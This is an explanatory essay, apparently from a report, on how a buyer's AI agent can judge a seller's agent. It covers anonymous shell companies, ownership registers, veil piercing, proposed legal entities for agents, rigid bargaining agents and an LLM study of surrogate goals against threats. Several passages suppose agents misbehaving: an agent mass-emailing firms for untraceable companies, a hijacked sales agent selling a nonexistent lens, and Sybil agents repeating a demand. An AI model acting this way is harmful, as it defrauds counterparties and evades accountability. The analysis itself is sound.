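Company records may not show who owns the company. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states let people form a limited liability company (LLC) without disclosing its owners. Delaware requires little more than an address and a registered agent, who accepts legal papers for the company. The owner on record may also be a *nominee*, who holds the shares for someone else. Ownership disclosure rules commonly cover only people who own at least 25% of a company or otherwise control it, so five people with 20% each may not be listed.

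If the check succeeds, the buyer can find out whether the owner is on a sanctions list or has left customers unpaid through earlier companies. But knowing the owner's name doesn't make the owner liable, and the buyer still won't know what the company has, since even a billionaire can own a company with no assets.

### The Global Shell Games experiments

Some firms set up companies for other people, for fees between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, says these firms should verify who their customers are. Two experiments called Global Shell Games tested whether they do.

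In the first round, described in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented customers and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) counts 7,146 approaches in the same round and reports a second round of about 5,400 in 2020–21. The invented customers were consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each asked what a company would cost and what identity documents the firm needed.

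The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it required a certified copy of a photo ID, partly compliant if it would accept an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it would form the company without any ID.

| Outcome, as a share of all approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm wanted certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
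| Firm wanted uncertified ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm wanted no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Among firms that replied, 22% did not ask for ID in the first round and about 25% did not in the second. On average, someone looking for an untraceable company would have had to write to 11 firms in the first round and 10 in the second. The lists of firms differed between rounds, so this is weak evidence that anonymous companies became easier to buy, but there is no sign that a decade of new ownership laws made it harder.

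Surprisingly, offers without ID were hardest to get from offshore financial centres. In the first round, it took more than 25 approaches to get one there, 12 in developing countries, and about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. Most American firms ignored the emails, but 274 of the 660 replies from the United States offered a company without ID. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar ranking from 1,639 firms. So a buyer who worries about hidden owners has no good reason to prefer a Delaware company to one from the Cayman Islands.

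The researchers also assigned the customers' backgrounds at random, to see whether firms took more care with suspicious customers. The table shows the average number of emails each type of customer had to send in the first round to get one offer that didn't require ID.

| Customer | Firms outside the US | US firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk: from a small, rich country with little corruption | 11.5 | 9.0 |
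| Corruption risk: works in government procurement, from a corrupt country | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorism risk: works for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia, from a country associated with terrorism | 18.5 | 17.4 |

The corruption profile made almost no difference. The terrorism profile made an untraceable company harder to get, but mainly because fewer firms answered. Outside the US, 58% of firms ignored this customer, compared with 45% for the low-risk one, and the share that asked for certified ID fell from 19% to 15%. Many firms seem to have avoided the customer instead of checking more carefully.

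The firms had only offered by email to set up a company, and some might have asked for ID later. The second round is also five years old. Still, an AI agent could email a hundred such firms in a few minutes, so needing eleven emails instead of five is hardly an obstacle.

Stricter laws are only loosely associated with better compliance. Findley, Gullo and colleagues scored the written rules in each jurisdiction, and these scores account for about 17% of the variation in compliance. The US was the most important case where practice fell well short of the rules.

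### What ownership registers contain

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) for a government database. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the US. Arbel and colleagues found that in January 2026 the exemption was still in place and only certain foreign companies had to report. So if Northlight is a Delaware LLC, it doesn't have to tell FinCEN who owns it. The buyer couldn't have searched the database anyway, because the Act reserves it for authorities and, with the company's consent, for banks and similar institutions.

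EU countries keep ownership registers too, and a 2018 directive opened them to everyone. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that public access violated owners' privacy. A 2024 directive instead gives access to people with a "legitimate interest". Journalists who investigate money laundering qualify, and so can people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering. Member states had until July 10, 2026 to put these access rules into national law. A buyer's agent may be able to see who owns a European seller, but it has to apply and give a reason, which is a lot of work for a purchase as small as one lens.

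A register is also unreliable if nobody checks its entries. Findley and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that British and EU registers didn't verify what owners declared. The British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began phasing in identity checks for directors and owners in November 2025, and the EU's 2024 directive requires registers to verify entries, with a deadline of July 2027.

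For a $1,000 deal, the quickest method is to ask Northlight who owns it and what evidence it can show. If Northlight refuses, the buyer can rely only on the company's own assets. A refusal doesn't prove fraud, because an honest American owner may have no duty to answer.

### When a court makes the owner pay

If Northlight fails, the buyer can ask a court to disregard the company and hold its owner liable. This is veil piercing. Cardozo, the judge in the paving-block case, complained in 1926 that this area of law was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor", and it hasn't become much clearer. Thompson sorted judges' reasons into categories, and several of them could apply to Northlight:

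- The company had far too little capital for its business.
- The owner paid personal bills from the company's account, or took money out that creditors should have received.
- The company kept no proper records and held no meetings.
- The owner misled customers about the company's finances or about who would pay.
- The owner controlled the company so completely that it never acted independently.

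Judges also call a company the owner's "alter ego" or "instrumentality", but these labels state the conclusion without giving a reason for it.

A company's lack of money is often not enough to make its owners personally liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which Carlton owned shares, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that the company's lack of money did not by itself allow the pedestrian to sue Carlton personally. Someone who runs a fleet of AI agents could copy this arrangement by setting up a separate company to own each agent.

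The rules also differ by state. A 1989 Texas statute limits an owner's liability for the company's contracts unless the owner used the company to commit actual fraud, mainly for personal benefit. A buyer who prepays is a contract creditor, so a Texas company may be riskier to deal with than one from a state where judges have more freedom to hold owners liable.

English courts pierce the veil on narrower grounds. In *Prest v. Petrodel* (2013), a wife going through a divorce sought houses that belonged to companies her husband controlled. Lord Sumption, one of the UK Supreme Court judges, used the case to separate two principles that earlier judges had often confused:

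- The *concealment principle* lets a court look behind a company to find out who really acted or who really owns something. The court is only establishing the facts, so it doesn't have to disregard the company.
- The *evasion principle* lets a court disregard the company if the person who controls it already has a legal duty and uses the company to escape it.

The standard example of evasion is a 1933 case about a former managing director who had promised not to take his old employer's customers. He set up a company to take them, and the court stopped both him and the company. The husband in *Prest* hadn't used his companies to escape a duty to his wife, so the court refused to pierce the veil. His wife still got the houses, because the court concluded that the companies held them on trust for him.

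If Northlight were an English company, the evasion principle would rarely help a buyer who had prepaid. The company owed the debt from the start, so its owner had no existing duty to evade. The principle would help more against some forms of whitewashing. If a court had ordered the owner to refund earlier customers and the owner had then moved everything to a new company, the owner couldn't rely on that company to protect the assets. Some of the other judges in *Prest* doubted that the two principles cover every case, so English law may not be quite this narrow.

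### How often creditors succeed

Several researchers have counted how often courts pierce the veil. Thompson examined American cases decided up to 1985, and Oh (2010) later assembled a larger collection in *Veil-Piercing*. *Disregarding the Salomon Principle* (Dignam and Oh, 2018) counts British cases and also reports the results of Charles Mitchell's 1999 study of English cases.

| Study | Cases | Courts pierced | More successful type of claim |
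| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson, US | 1,583 | 40.2% | Contract (42%, against 31% for tort) |
| Oh, US | 2,908 | 48.5% | Tort |
| Mitchell, England | 290 | 47.2% | Contract |
| Dignam and Oh, UK | 213 | 35.7% | Tort |

A *tort* is a wrong, such as careless driving, for which the victim can sue without having a contract. Thompson found that courts pierced the veil at a higher rate for contract claims than for tort claims. Lawyers had expected the opposite, because an injured pedestrian never chose to deal with the company, while a supplier could have asked for a deposit. One reason for the difference was that many contract cases involved possible deception, and courts pierced the veil in almost every case where they found deception. But the rate was still higher for contract claims after Thompson removed the cases with misrepresentation.

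Oh had almost twice as many cases, examined fraud separately, and found the pattern lawyers had expected. The two British studies disagree in the same way, although they also counted decisions differently. Mitchell included the decision at each level of court, while Dignam and Oh used only the latest decision in each case. A buyer therefore can't learn much from the contract-or-tort result.

The studies agree more on other points. Claims that involve fraud do well in both of the later studies. Neither Thompson nor Dignam and Oh found any successful claims against a company with widely held shares, but Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in half the cases against companies with one shareholder. Courts also hold individual owners liable more often than parent companies, which surprised Oh. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, in *If the Veil Doesn’t Fit*, found that American success rates showed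 no significant downward trend over time and that courts apply the same doctrine to LLCs almost everywhere.

*Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil?* (Gevurtz, 2025) examined more than 300 recent decisions in which creditors won, to test critics' claim that the doctrine is so irrational that courts should abolish it. In about three-quarters of the decisions, the court could rationally have found that the owner deceived creditors or improperly took assets out of the company, two grounds that most lawyers accept. This is fairly reassuring for owners, though the test is lenient and about a quarter of the decisions failed it. It is less reassuring for creditors, because the study left out the cases they lost, and courts may have turned away many who deserved to win.

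Given the finding about deception, a buyer's agent should ask before paying whether Northlight has the lens in stock, how much money the company has and who will pay any refund, and then save the answers. If the answers turn out to be lies, they are the buyer's best evidence in court.

### Why 40% is not the buyer's chance

Thompson warns that reported cases may not represent all decided cases, let alone disputes that parties settle or never take to court. A creditor of an empty company therefore can't assume a 40% chance of getting paid.

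Settlements and abandoned claims can distort the success rate in either direction. An owner who has obviously emptied the company may pay before trial, which removes some of the creditors' easiest wins. A creditor with a hopeless claim usually drops it. The cases that reach judgment tend to be ones both sides thought they might win, so the success rate partly reflects which disputes were hard to predict.

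The gap could be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose empty companies leave 1,000 customers unpaid, and 900 of them do nothing because the sums are small or they can't find the owner. Of the 100 who sue, 60 never reach a judgment, though 20 of those get a settlement. Courts decide the other 40 cases and pierce in 16 of them, or 40%. Only 36 of the 1,000 customers, or 3.6%, recover anything.

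Winning doesn't guarantee payment either, since the owner may be abroad or have no money. For a single $1,000 debt, a 40% chance of full payment is worth $400, and the legal fees would probably be much higher. Veil piercing may deter an owner who cheats 500 people, if they sue together or a liquidator acts for them, but someone who bought a single lens should assume it is worth nothing.

### Giving agents their own legal entity

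Some legal scholars want to create a type of company specifically for AI agents. Arbel and colleagues propose the *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued.

Anyone forming an A-corp would have to disclose its human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. A registry would list the company's number and public keys. The AI agent in charge would hold a master key and could give other agents narrower permissions, such as making purchases up to $100. A counterparty could check an agent's signature and limits against the registry in a fraction of a second.

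The checks resemble those for the credentials in the previous section, but the legal effect would be stronger. Whatever an agent did with a valid key would count as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp couldn't defend itself by arguing that a sub-agent had misbehaved. If someone hijacked Northlight's sales agent and used it to sell a lens that didn't exist, Northlight would apparently still owe the buyer a refund.

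Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp to solve two problems. The first, which they call *thin identity*, is connecting an AI's actions to a human who may have to answer for them. The second, *thick identity*, is working out which AI systems act together towards the same goals, so that a penalty falls on the right ones. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so if the A-corp holds both and can lose them in a lawsuit, the agent in charge has a reason to keep promises and to give powers only to agents it trusts. A-corps that choose badly should run out of money and disappear. This is a prediction about future agents, and nobody has tested it with a real A-corp.

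It's unclear how much a buyer would learn about the owner. Arbel and colleagues describe ownership as transparent, but they also compare the credential to a credit card, which a shop can accept while the bank keeps the link to the cardholder private unless legal process requires disclosure. If the owner's name were hidden like this, one person could own forty A-corps that looked unrelated. Before treating them as separate parties, a buyer would need the registry to show whether they had a common owner, even if it didn't name that owner.

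In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes registering the agents themselves, in three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds facts about the agent in return for legal protections. According to Blycha and colleagues, these facts include what the agent does, who is responsible for deploying it, what data it can use and how much autonomy it has. Full registration requires a *surety bond*, which is money or a guarantor's promise that pays out if the agent's side defaults. It also requires disputes to be settled through a *Ricardian contract*, which both people and software can read.

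Werbach would put the registry on a blockchain, which Arbel and colleagues oppose because they want the state to be able to control it. Werbach also expects registration to spread without a government mandate, because it would make agents easier to insure. Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to require A-corps for AI agents that deal with the public. They would also make counterparties check credentials. They suggest that those who fail to do so could share liability, so letting an agent deal with unidentified strangers could itself be a legal risk.

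| Form | What a counterparty could identify | What must stand behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary American LLC | The company and its registered agent, often not its owner | No general minimum |
| A-corp | The company, its keys and its agents' limits; the owner, at least through legal process | No minimum in the proposal |
| Werbach's basic tier | The agent's identifier | Nothing |
| Werbach's standard tier | The agent's function and responsible deployer | No bond |
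| Werbach's full tier | The same | A surety bond |

### Whether an A-corp could be a new kind of shell

An A-corp could easily have as few assets as any other company. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for its owners, partly because this would encourage people to use the form, and they don't propose a minimum level of capital. They expect A-corps to hold different amounts, and counterparties to refuse important deals with those that couldn't cover a loss. So the buyer still has to find out what assets the company has.

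They reply that limited liability doesn't protect owners completely. Owners can lose whatever they have put in, and courts can pierce the veil if an A-corp has too little capital or hides a fraud. They want judges to be strict with owners who abuse the corporate form, and if that isn't enough, they would accept unlimited liability. But veil piercing is slow and uncertain, and it would be a poor remedy for thousands of small debts run up by agents that can start and stop doing business within a day.

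Arbel and colleagues also doubt that people will create a separate A-corp for every agent. Registration and capital cost money, and AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with customers. But AT&T has a valuable name and a lot to lose, so Carlton's taxi companies are a better guide to what a small operator might do, especially if an AI agent can handle the paperwork.

The agent's incentive also depends on the A-corp having assets to lose. An A-corp with $12,000 left and $500,000 of debts can't lose more than $12,000, so the threat of a lawsuit barely affects what its agent does next. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a human owner may take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and wind it up. The agent's good intentions and careful choice of sub-agents wouldn't help the buyers then.

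Werbach's full tier deals with this more directly, because the owner can't get at the bond. The bond still has to match what the agent could owe. A $10,000 bond behind 500 unpaid orders of $1,000 would give each buyer $20. To protect buyers, the required bond would have to rise as the agent took more orders, and the registry would have to show how much of it earlier claims had used up.

Other critics object to any legal status for AI agents. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling them. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any such human. The A-corp partly addresses this by requiring a human owner.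 But an owner isn't the same as an officeholder, because limited liability protects the owner, who may also know nothing about a particular sale.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms. LoPucki expects them to be useful mainly for crime and to move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could control access to their own markets and to computing power. They also address the worry that an AI might behave well until it has enough money to do serious harm, answering that money inside an A-corp is at least visible, so courts can confiscate it.

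On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would open financial, economic and political systems to AI. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues largely accept this criticism of the bill. The bill would make a company answer for its agents' harms with its assets and put "Automatizada" in its name. But it doesn't provide for a registry of keys or disclosure of beneficial owners, so a victim might never find out which company to sue. Arbel and colleagues think that adding these would make corporate personhood a way to restrain AI.

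Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) propose that Delaware create a legal entity for agents, called the AIC. They warn that otherwise the business will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Nay runs a company, Norm Ai, and the two are inviting companies that build agents to help develop the idea. The Global Shell Games results suggest some caution about the warning, since anonymous companies were easier to get from American firms than from offshore ones.

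### How the company's assets change the $1,000 decision

Until now, the buyer has needed an 83% chance of delivery, on the assumption that it gets nothing back if the lens never comes. Money behind the company lowers that figure. If the buyer expects to recover an amount R after costs, it gains $200 when the seller delivers and loses $1,000 − R when it doesn't. It breaks even when

chance of delivery = ($1,000 − R) / ($1,200 − R)

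| What stands behind Northlight | Expected recovery | Chance of delivery needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | 83% |
| $12,000 shared among 500 unpaid buyers | $24 | 83% |
| Assets that would cover half the debt | $500 | 71% |
| An insurer that refunds $900 | $900 | 33% |

The owner's name isn't in the table because knowing it doesn't get the buyer a refund. It can still change how likely the buyer thinks delivery is, for instance if the owner has run a respected shop for twenty years or has closed three companies that still owed money. If the owner is rich and the company isn't, the buyer can ask the owner to guarantee the refund personally. That guarantee is a separate contract, so the buyer could enforce it without piercing the corporate veil.

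## Judging what the agent was made for

A guarantee protects the buyer against the lens never arriving, but not against overpaying for it. Even when the seller is honest and has money, the price depends partly on what the agent's maker built it to do. Some makers want an agent that finds a price both sides like, while others want one that rejects every reasonable offer, so the buyer has to accept a bad price or go without.

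Suppose Northlight paid $800 for the lens, which is worth $1,200 to the buyer. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no sale, and $1,000 splits the $400 gain equally.

### Agents that can't lower their price

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. In its main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer merely claims to have a limit of $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe it. But if the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. This is strategic delegation. The essay later became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

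A representative can also help its principal by having different incentives. In Schelling's example, a car insurer can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

AI makes the tactic easy to use. Northlight can add a minimum price of $1,150 to its agent's code in one line, and the agent won't get tired or worry about losing a commission. If the buyer's agent can agree to any price below $1,200, it should accept $1,150, since a gain of $50 is better than nothing. Northlight then makes $350 instead of $200.

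The buyer's maker can do the same with a maximum price of $850. The table shows what each side gains.

| | Buyer's agent is flexible | Buyer's agent can't go above $850 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller's agent is flexible | Seller $200, buyer $200 | Seller $50, buyer $350 |
| Seller's agent can't go below $1,150 | Seller $350, buyer $50 | No sale |

Schelling describes how two people who bargain by letter can fail to reach a deal. Each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and the offers are incompatible.

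If makers on both sides keep switching to whichever design earns more, and neither side gets used to giving way, the share of rigid agents settles at 75%. About 56% of meetings then end without a sale, and each side's average gain falls from $200 to $87.50. Yet no single maker would earn more by switching back to a flexible agent.

Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models this kind of deadlock formally. Following Schelling, Dutta defines commitment by how much a bargainer would lose by backing down. In this model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, while others may face delay. Two agents that have never met would be in the second group.

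### Visible and hidden instructions

A limit changes the other side's behaviour only if the other side knows about it. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied principals who hire representatives under contracts that everyone can see. They proved that such contracts can make any *Pareto optimal* outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, the only equilibrium. So visible instructions can support cooperation as well as hard bargaining. Their example is two competing firms deciding how much to produce, where cooperation could hurt the firms' customers.

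Hidden instructions are much weaker. If the buyer can't see Northlight's minimum price, the minimum doesn't affect what the buyer offers. It only makes the agent refuse $1,000, which Northlight would have liked to accept. Northlight therefore does best by secretly telling its agent to take anything above $800. A buyer who understands this will treat any talk of a minimum as a bluff.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that hidden contracts leave equilibrium outcomes unchanged, but only under certain conditions, including that everyone knows some contract would solve the usual problems of getting a representative to do what its principal wants. Katz expects this condition to fail in most real cases. When it fails, terms that a principal writes for ordinary reasons can commit the representative as a side effect. With AI agents, one such reason is security. A shop may set a firm minimum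 price because it fears customers will trick its agent into selling a lens for $1. A buyer who knows shops do this has some reason to believe in a minimum it can't see.

The decision to use a representative may also be informative. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) analyses a version of the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer suggests a division of money and a responder can only accept or refuse. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer does the reverse. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer.

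Now suppose the responder can pay to hire a delegate under a contract that the proposer can't see. A "tough" contract pays the delegate for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. A "weak" contract pays the delegate for accepting either. Nobody would pay a delegate to accept $1 when they could accept it themselves for free, so the proposer should conclude that the contract is tough and make the high offer. A low offer makes sense only if the chance of a weak contract is at least one in five, because a one-in-five chance of $5 is worth as much as a certain $1. In another equilibrium, the responder never hires a delegate because the proposer would assume the contract was weak, but Koçkesen and Ok argue convincingly that this belief is unreasonable.

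Real people didn't reason this way in an ultimatum game experiment. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate whose contract was hidden, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a low offer. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, even though the delegate didn't commit them to anything.

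The argument is even weaker for AI agents, because it assumes that delegating costs enough that people need a reason to do it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that companies can use AI agents to bargain with suppliers that aren't worth a human negotiator's time, in which case they are just saving money. It is also unclear whether people bargain more or less honestly through agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people acted more fairly through a programmed agent, but also work in which delegation led to selfishness and cheating.

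Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the principal can't change the contract once the game begins. Northlight can probably edit its agent's minimum price in a few seconds, so even a buyer who has seen the minimum can't be sure it will last.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

If the buyer always accepts $1,150, makers have a strong incentive to build rigid agents, but if it always refuses, it loses $50 each time it meets one. An unusual branch of decision theory offers a compromise between these two policies.

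In the standard analysis of the ultimatum game with $10 to divide, a responder offered $1 accepts because it can no longer influence the offer. A proposer who knows this offers $1. The page *ultimatum game* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, compares this analysis with *logical decision theory*, in which the responder considers that the proposer may have predicted its decision before making the offer. A responder that predictably refuses unfair offers should receive better ones.

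Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the theory's main developers, worked out a milder version of refusal, in which the responder still accepts most unfair offers. Suppose $5 each is fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer averages slightly less than $5 (5/6 × $6 = $5) and would have done better to make the fair offer. Mikhail Samin's *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* extends this approach to threats and other demands.

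In general, if the fair share is F and the proposer wants to keep K, which is more than F:

probability of accepting = slightly less than F / K

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability just under | Responder's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | $5 | Always accept | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

The responder should refuse unfair offers often enough that a greedier proposer always earns a little less on average. *Probabilistic Negotiation* reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky argues against refusing every time, because an unfair offer could be an honest mistake. The aim is to take away the profit from the unfair offer without punishing the proposer further.

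For the lens, the fair gain is $200 and the rigid agent would keep $350, so the buyer's agent should accept with a probability just under 57%. Northlight then gains nothing on average from its minimum price. The buyer averages about $29 when it faces such an agent, instead of the $50 it would get by always accepting, but it discourages others from using the same tactic.

The rule has a serious weakness if the proposer can try again. A proposer could demand $9, which succeeds 5/9 of the time, and offer an even split after any refusal, for an average of about $7.20. Samin suggests turning down all early offers and making counteroffers until the other side reaches its final position, and only then leaving the decision to chance. But a commenter on the post points out that a seller may have a good reason to return with a better offer, such as having done worse than expected with other buyers.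 The commenter doesn't know of a strategy that allows for this and can't be exploited.

Northlight could also respond to a refusal by sending a second agent under another name, known as a Sybil, with the same demand. If each attempt has a 57% chance of success, Northlight's overall chance would be 82%, and it would average $286. The buyer has to make one random decision for each principal, so it needs to know which agents share a principal.

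The rule also relies on an idea of what is fair. If a seller sincerely believes that it deserves $6 of the $10, one deal in six fails even though nobody tried to cheat. Another commenter fears that in complicated deals, which allow many views of fairness, such failures could waste almost as much as never giving in. The responder could reduce the waste by revising its idea of fairness after each failure, but a stubborn opponent could then push it towards accepting less.

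### Whether it matters who sent a stone

Samin applies the same rule to an opponent that can't respond to anything. Samin recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like a person who makes the same demand, because "ignoring the internals" means people will throw fewer stones at you. In this view, it doesn't matter whether Northlight's agent can lower its price.

A reader objected that a driver should swerve if a boulder rolls into the road, or if an animal that can't reason about the driver's policy runs at the car. If so, anyone who wants something has a reason to look like a boulder. Samin replied that the driver should swerve for a natural boulder, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to fall. But the driver shouldn't swerve for a boulder that somebody created to influence drivers.

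Another commenter focused on who benefits. Someone who becomes as unyielding as a rock for one negotiation and then enjoys the proceeds is still a full participant. If they send a minion instead, the sender is the party that matters. A third commenter gave the everyday example of customer service, where a company employs people whose main task is to send complainers away with nothing.

These comments change the advice more than Samin admits. A buyer can ignore an agent's internals without knowing where the agent came from, but has to know a boulder's origin to tell whether it is natural or planted. The two positions are compatible if the buyer ignores whether the agent can compromise and asks why it can't. English courts ask a similar question when they apply the evasion principle to a company that someone uses to escape an existing duty.

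The reason for a limit may be hard to identify even in simple cases. On LessWrong, gwillen compared a family pizzeria, which might sell a leftover slice at a discount, with a chain store where customers pay the menu price because staff have no authority to haggle. Yudkowsky objected that this can't be stable among ideal reasoners, because they would treat an employee without authority the same as an owner who refuses to haggle. Others replied that real customers can't tell which limits a company needs and which it chose for advantage. Many limits probably serve both purposes, since a rule that stops staff from giving food away also stops customers from bargaining.

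### What it is worth to know the purpose

Suppose an agent sells a small data set for $19. The buyer values it at $20 and believes that it costs $10 to produce, so the agent seems to be demanding $9 of a $10 gain. There are two possible explanations:

- The cost really is $10, and the maker built the agent to refuse anything below $19.
- The cost is $18, perhaps because the maker has to pay for a licence. The real gain from the sale is only $2, and $19 splits it evenly.

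If the buyer can't tell a rigid agent from one whose seller has high costs, it has to treat them alike. To make rigid agents unprofitable, it accepts such offers with a probability just under 5/9. This deters rigid agents, but out of 90 high-cost sellers making fair offers, it also turns away about 40. Each lost sale would have earned the buyer and the seller $1 apiece.

If the buyer reliably knows why the agent can't go lower, it can accept all 90 of these offers and still use the 5/9 rule on the rigid agents. The buyer gains $40, or about 44 cents per honest seller, and the sellers gain as much. So an automatic check that costs a cent is worth making, but an hour of investigation isn't. The gains grow with the size of the deal.

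The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that makers of rigid agents can fake it one time in five. Each success earns them $9, so to keep their average below $5, the buyer can accept at most 44% of agents without evidence, instead of 56%. If more than 56% of fakes succeeded, accepting every agent with the evidence would push the makers' average above $5, even if the buyer refused all the others.

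### Threats, and why both sides can commit

An agent that makes threats can do much more damage than a rigid seller, which can only withhold a sale. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money. Pressing it would cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it.

Samin proposes giving in just rarely enough to make the threat unprofitable. Alice gains $1,000 if Bob gives in and loses $500 if she has to press the button, so she loses money on average if he gives in less than a third of the time. If Bob doesn't know what the threat would cost her, Samin advises him not to give in. The policy is cheap for Bob only if it prevents the threat. If Alice threatens him anyway and always carries out her threats, giving in a third of the time costs him $7,000 on average, compared with $1,000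 for giving in every time.

Bob also has to recognise threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion by comparison with a "default option", roughly what someone would have done if they were just pursuing their own interests, though it calls the idea vague. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage isn't making a threat in this sense, because repossession is in its own interest anyway. Nor is a seller who would really rather keep the lens than take $1,000 for it. To apply the definition to an agent, Bob has to ask what its maker would have done if nobody could be pressured.

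One commenter on Samin's post raised a deeper objection, that Bob and Alice seem at first to be in the same position. Bob wants to commit to refusing whatever Alice does, so that she has no reason to threaten him. Alice wants to commit to threatening him and following through whatever he does, so that he has no reason to refuse. If both commit, Alice presses the button, and the theory doesn't show why Bob's commitment should come first.

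*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no clear winner even if both sides can read each other's source code. It also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can make commitments that the better predictor will foresee and have to work around. Schelling made a similar point about bargaining by letter, where being unable to receive messages can help, as long as the other side knows it.

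Factors outside the two-party game could break the tie. For example, potential victims could agree to refuse together, or to punish anyone who carries out a threat. But the commenter thinks other factors may favour the threatener, and it isn't obvious which are stronger. For now, the rule seems much safer for negotiating prices than for responding to threats. If it fails in a negotiation over a lens, the buyer loses $50 and can look for another.

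The mathematical basis is also incomplete. One reader asked for a version of logical decision theory that would imply Samin's results, and another recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem. The 5/6 is simple arithmetic, but it assumes that the proposer can predict the responder's rule and will act on the prediction. Nobody in the discussion offered a proof that ideal agents would choose this rule. Dutta's model is formal, but it deals with what a party loses by backing down, not with programs that predict each other.

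The same gap appears in an example about a rock with "$9" painted on it. One commenter argued that the rock does better than a logical decision theorist, who would accept the remaining $1 because it is better than nothing. Under the probabilistic rule, the rock averages slightly less than $5, which removes the advantage. But the rule discourages people from making such rocks only if they know about it. An operator who launches a thousand rigid agents without studying how buyers respond will cause many failed deals before learning anything.

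### Surrogate goals

Another response to threats is to make them less harmful when someone carries them out. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) proposes giving an agent an extra goal that its principal doesn't care about, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener can then threaten to make the sphere instead of hurting anyone. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses, the threatener carries out the threat by making a harmless sphere.

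In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues use a more practical goal. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's agent can care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. A threat to burn the money then puts the same pressure on the agent, and carrying it out costs Alice the same but doesn't hurt Bob.

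They tested this on 101 invented scenarios, such as a fraudulent company threatening to spread rumours about a restaurant. Each scenario had an ordinary threat and an equivalent one to burn money. The goal was for the model to give in equally often to both. Simply instructing the model to adopt the new goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better:

- *Fine-tuning* trained the model further on examples of the desired responses.
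- A three-step method used separate prompts. The first asked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, and the second rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one. The third asked for a response without revealing that anything had changed.

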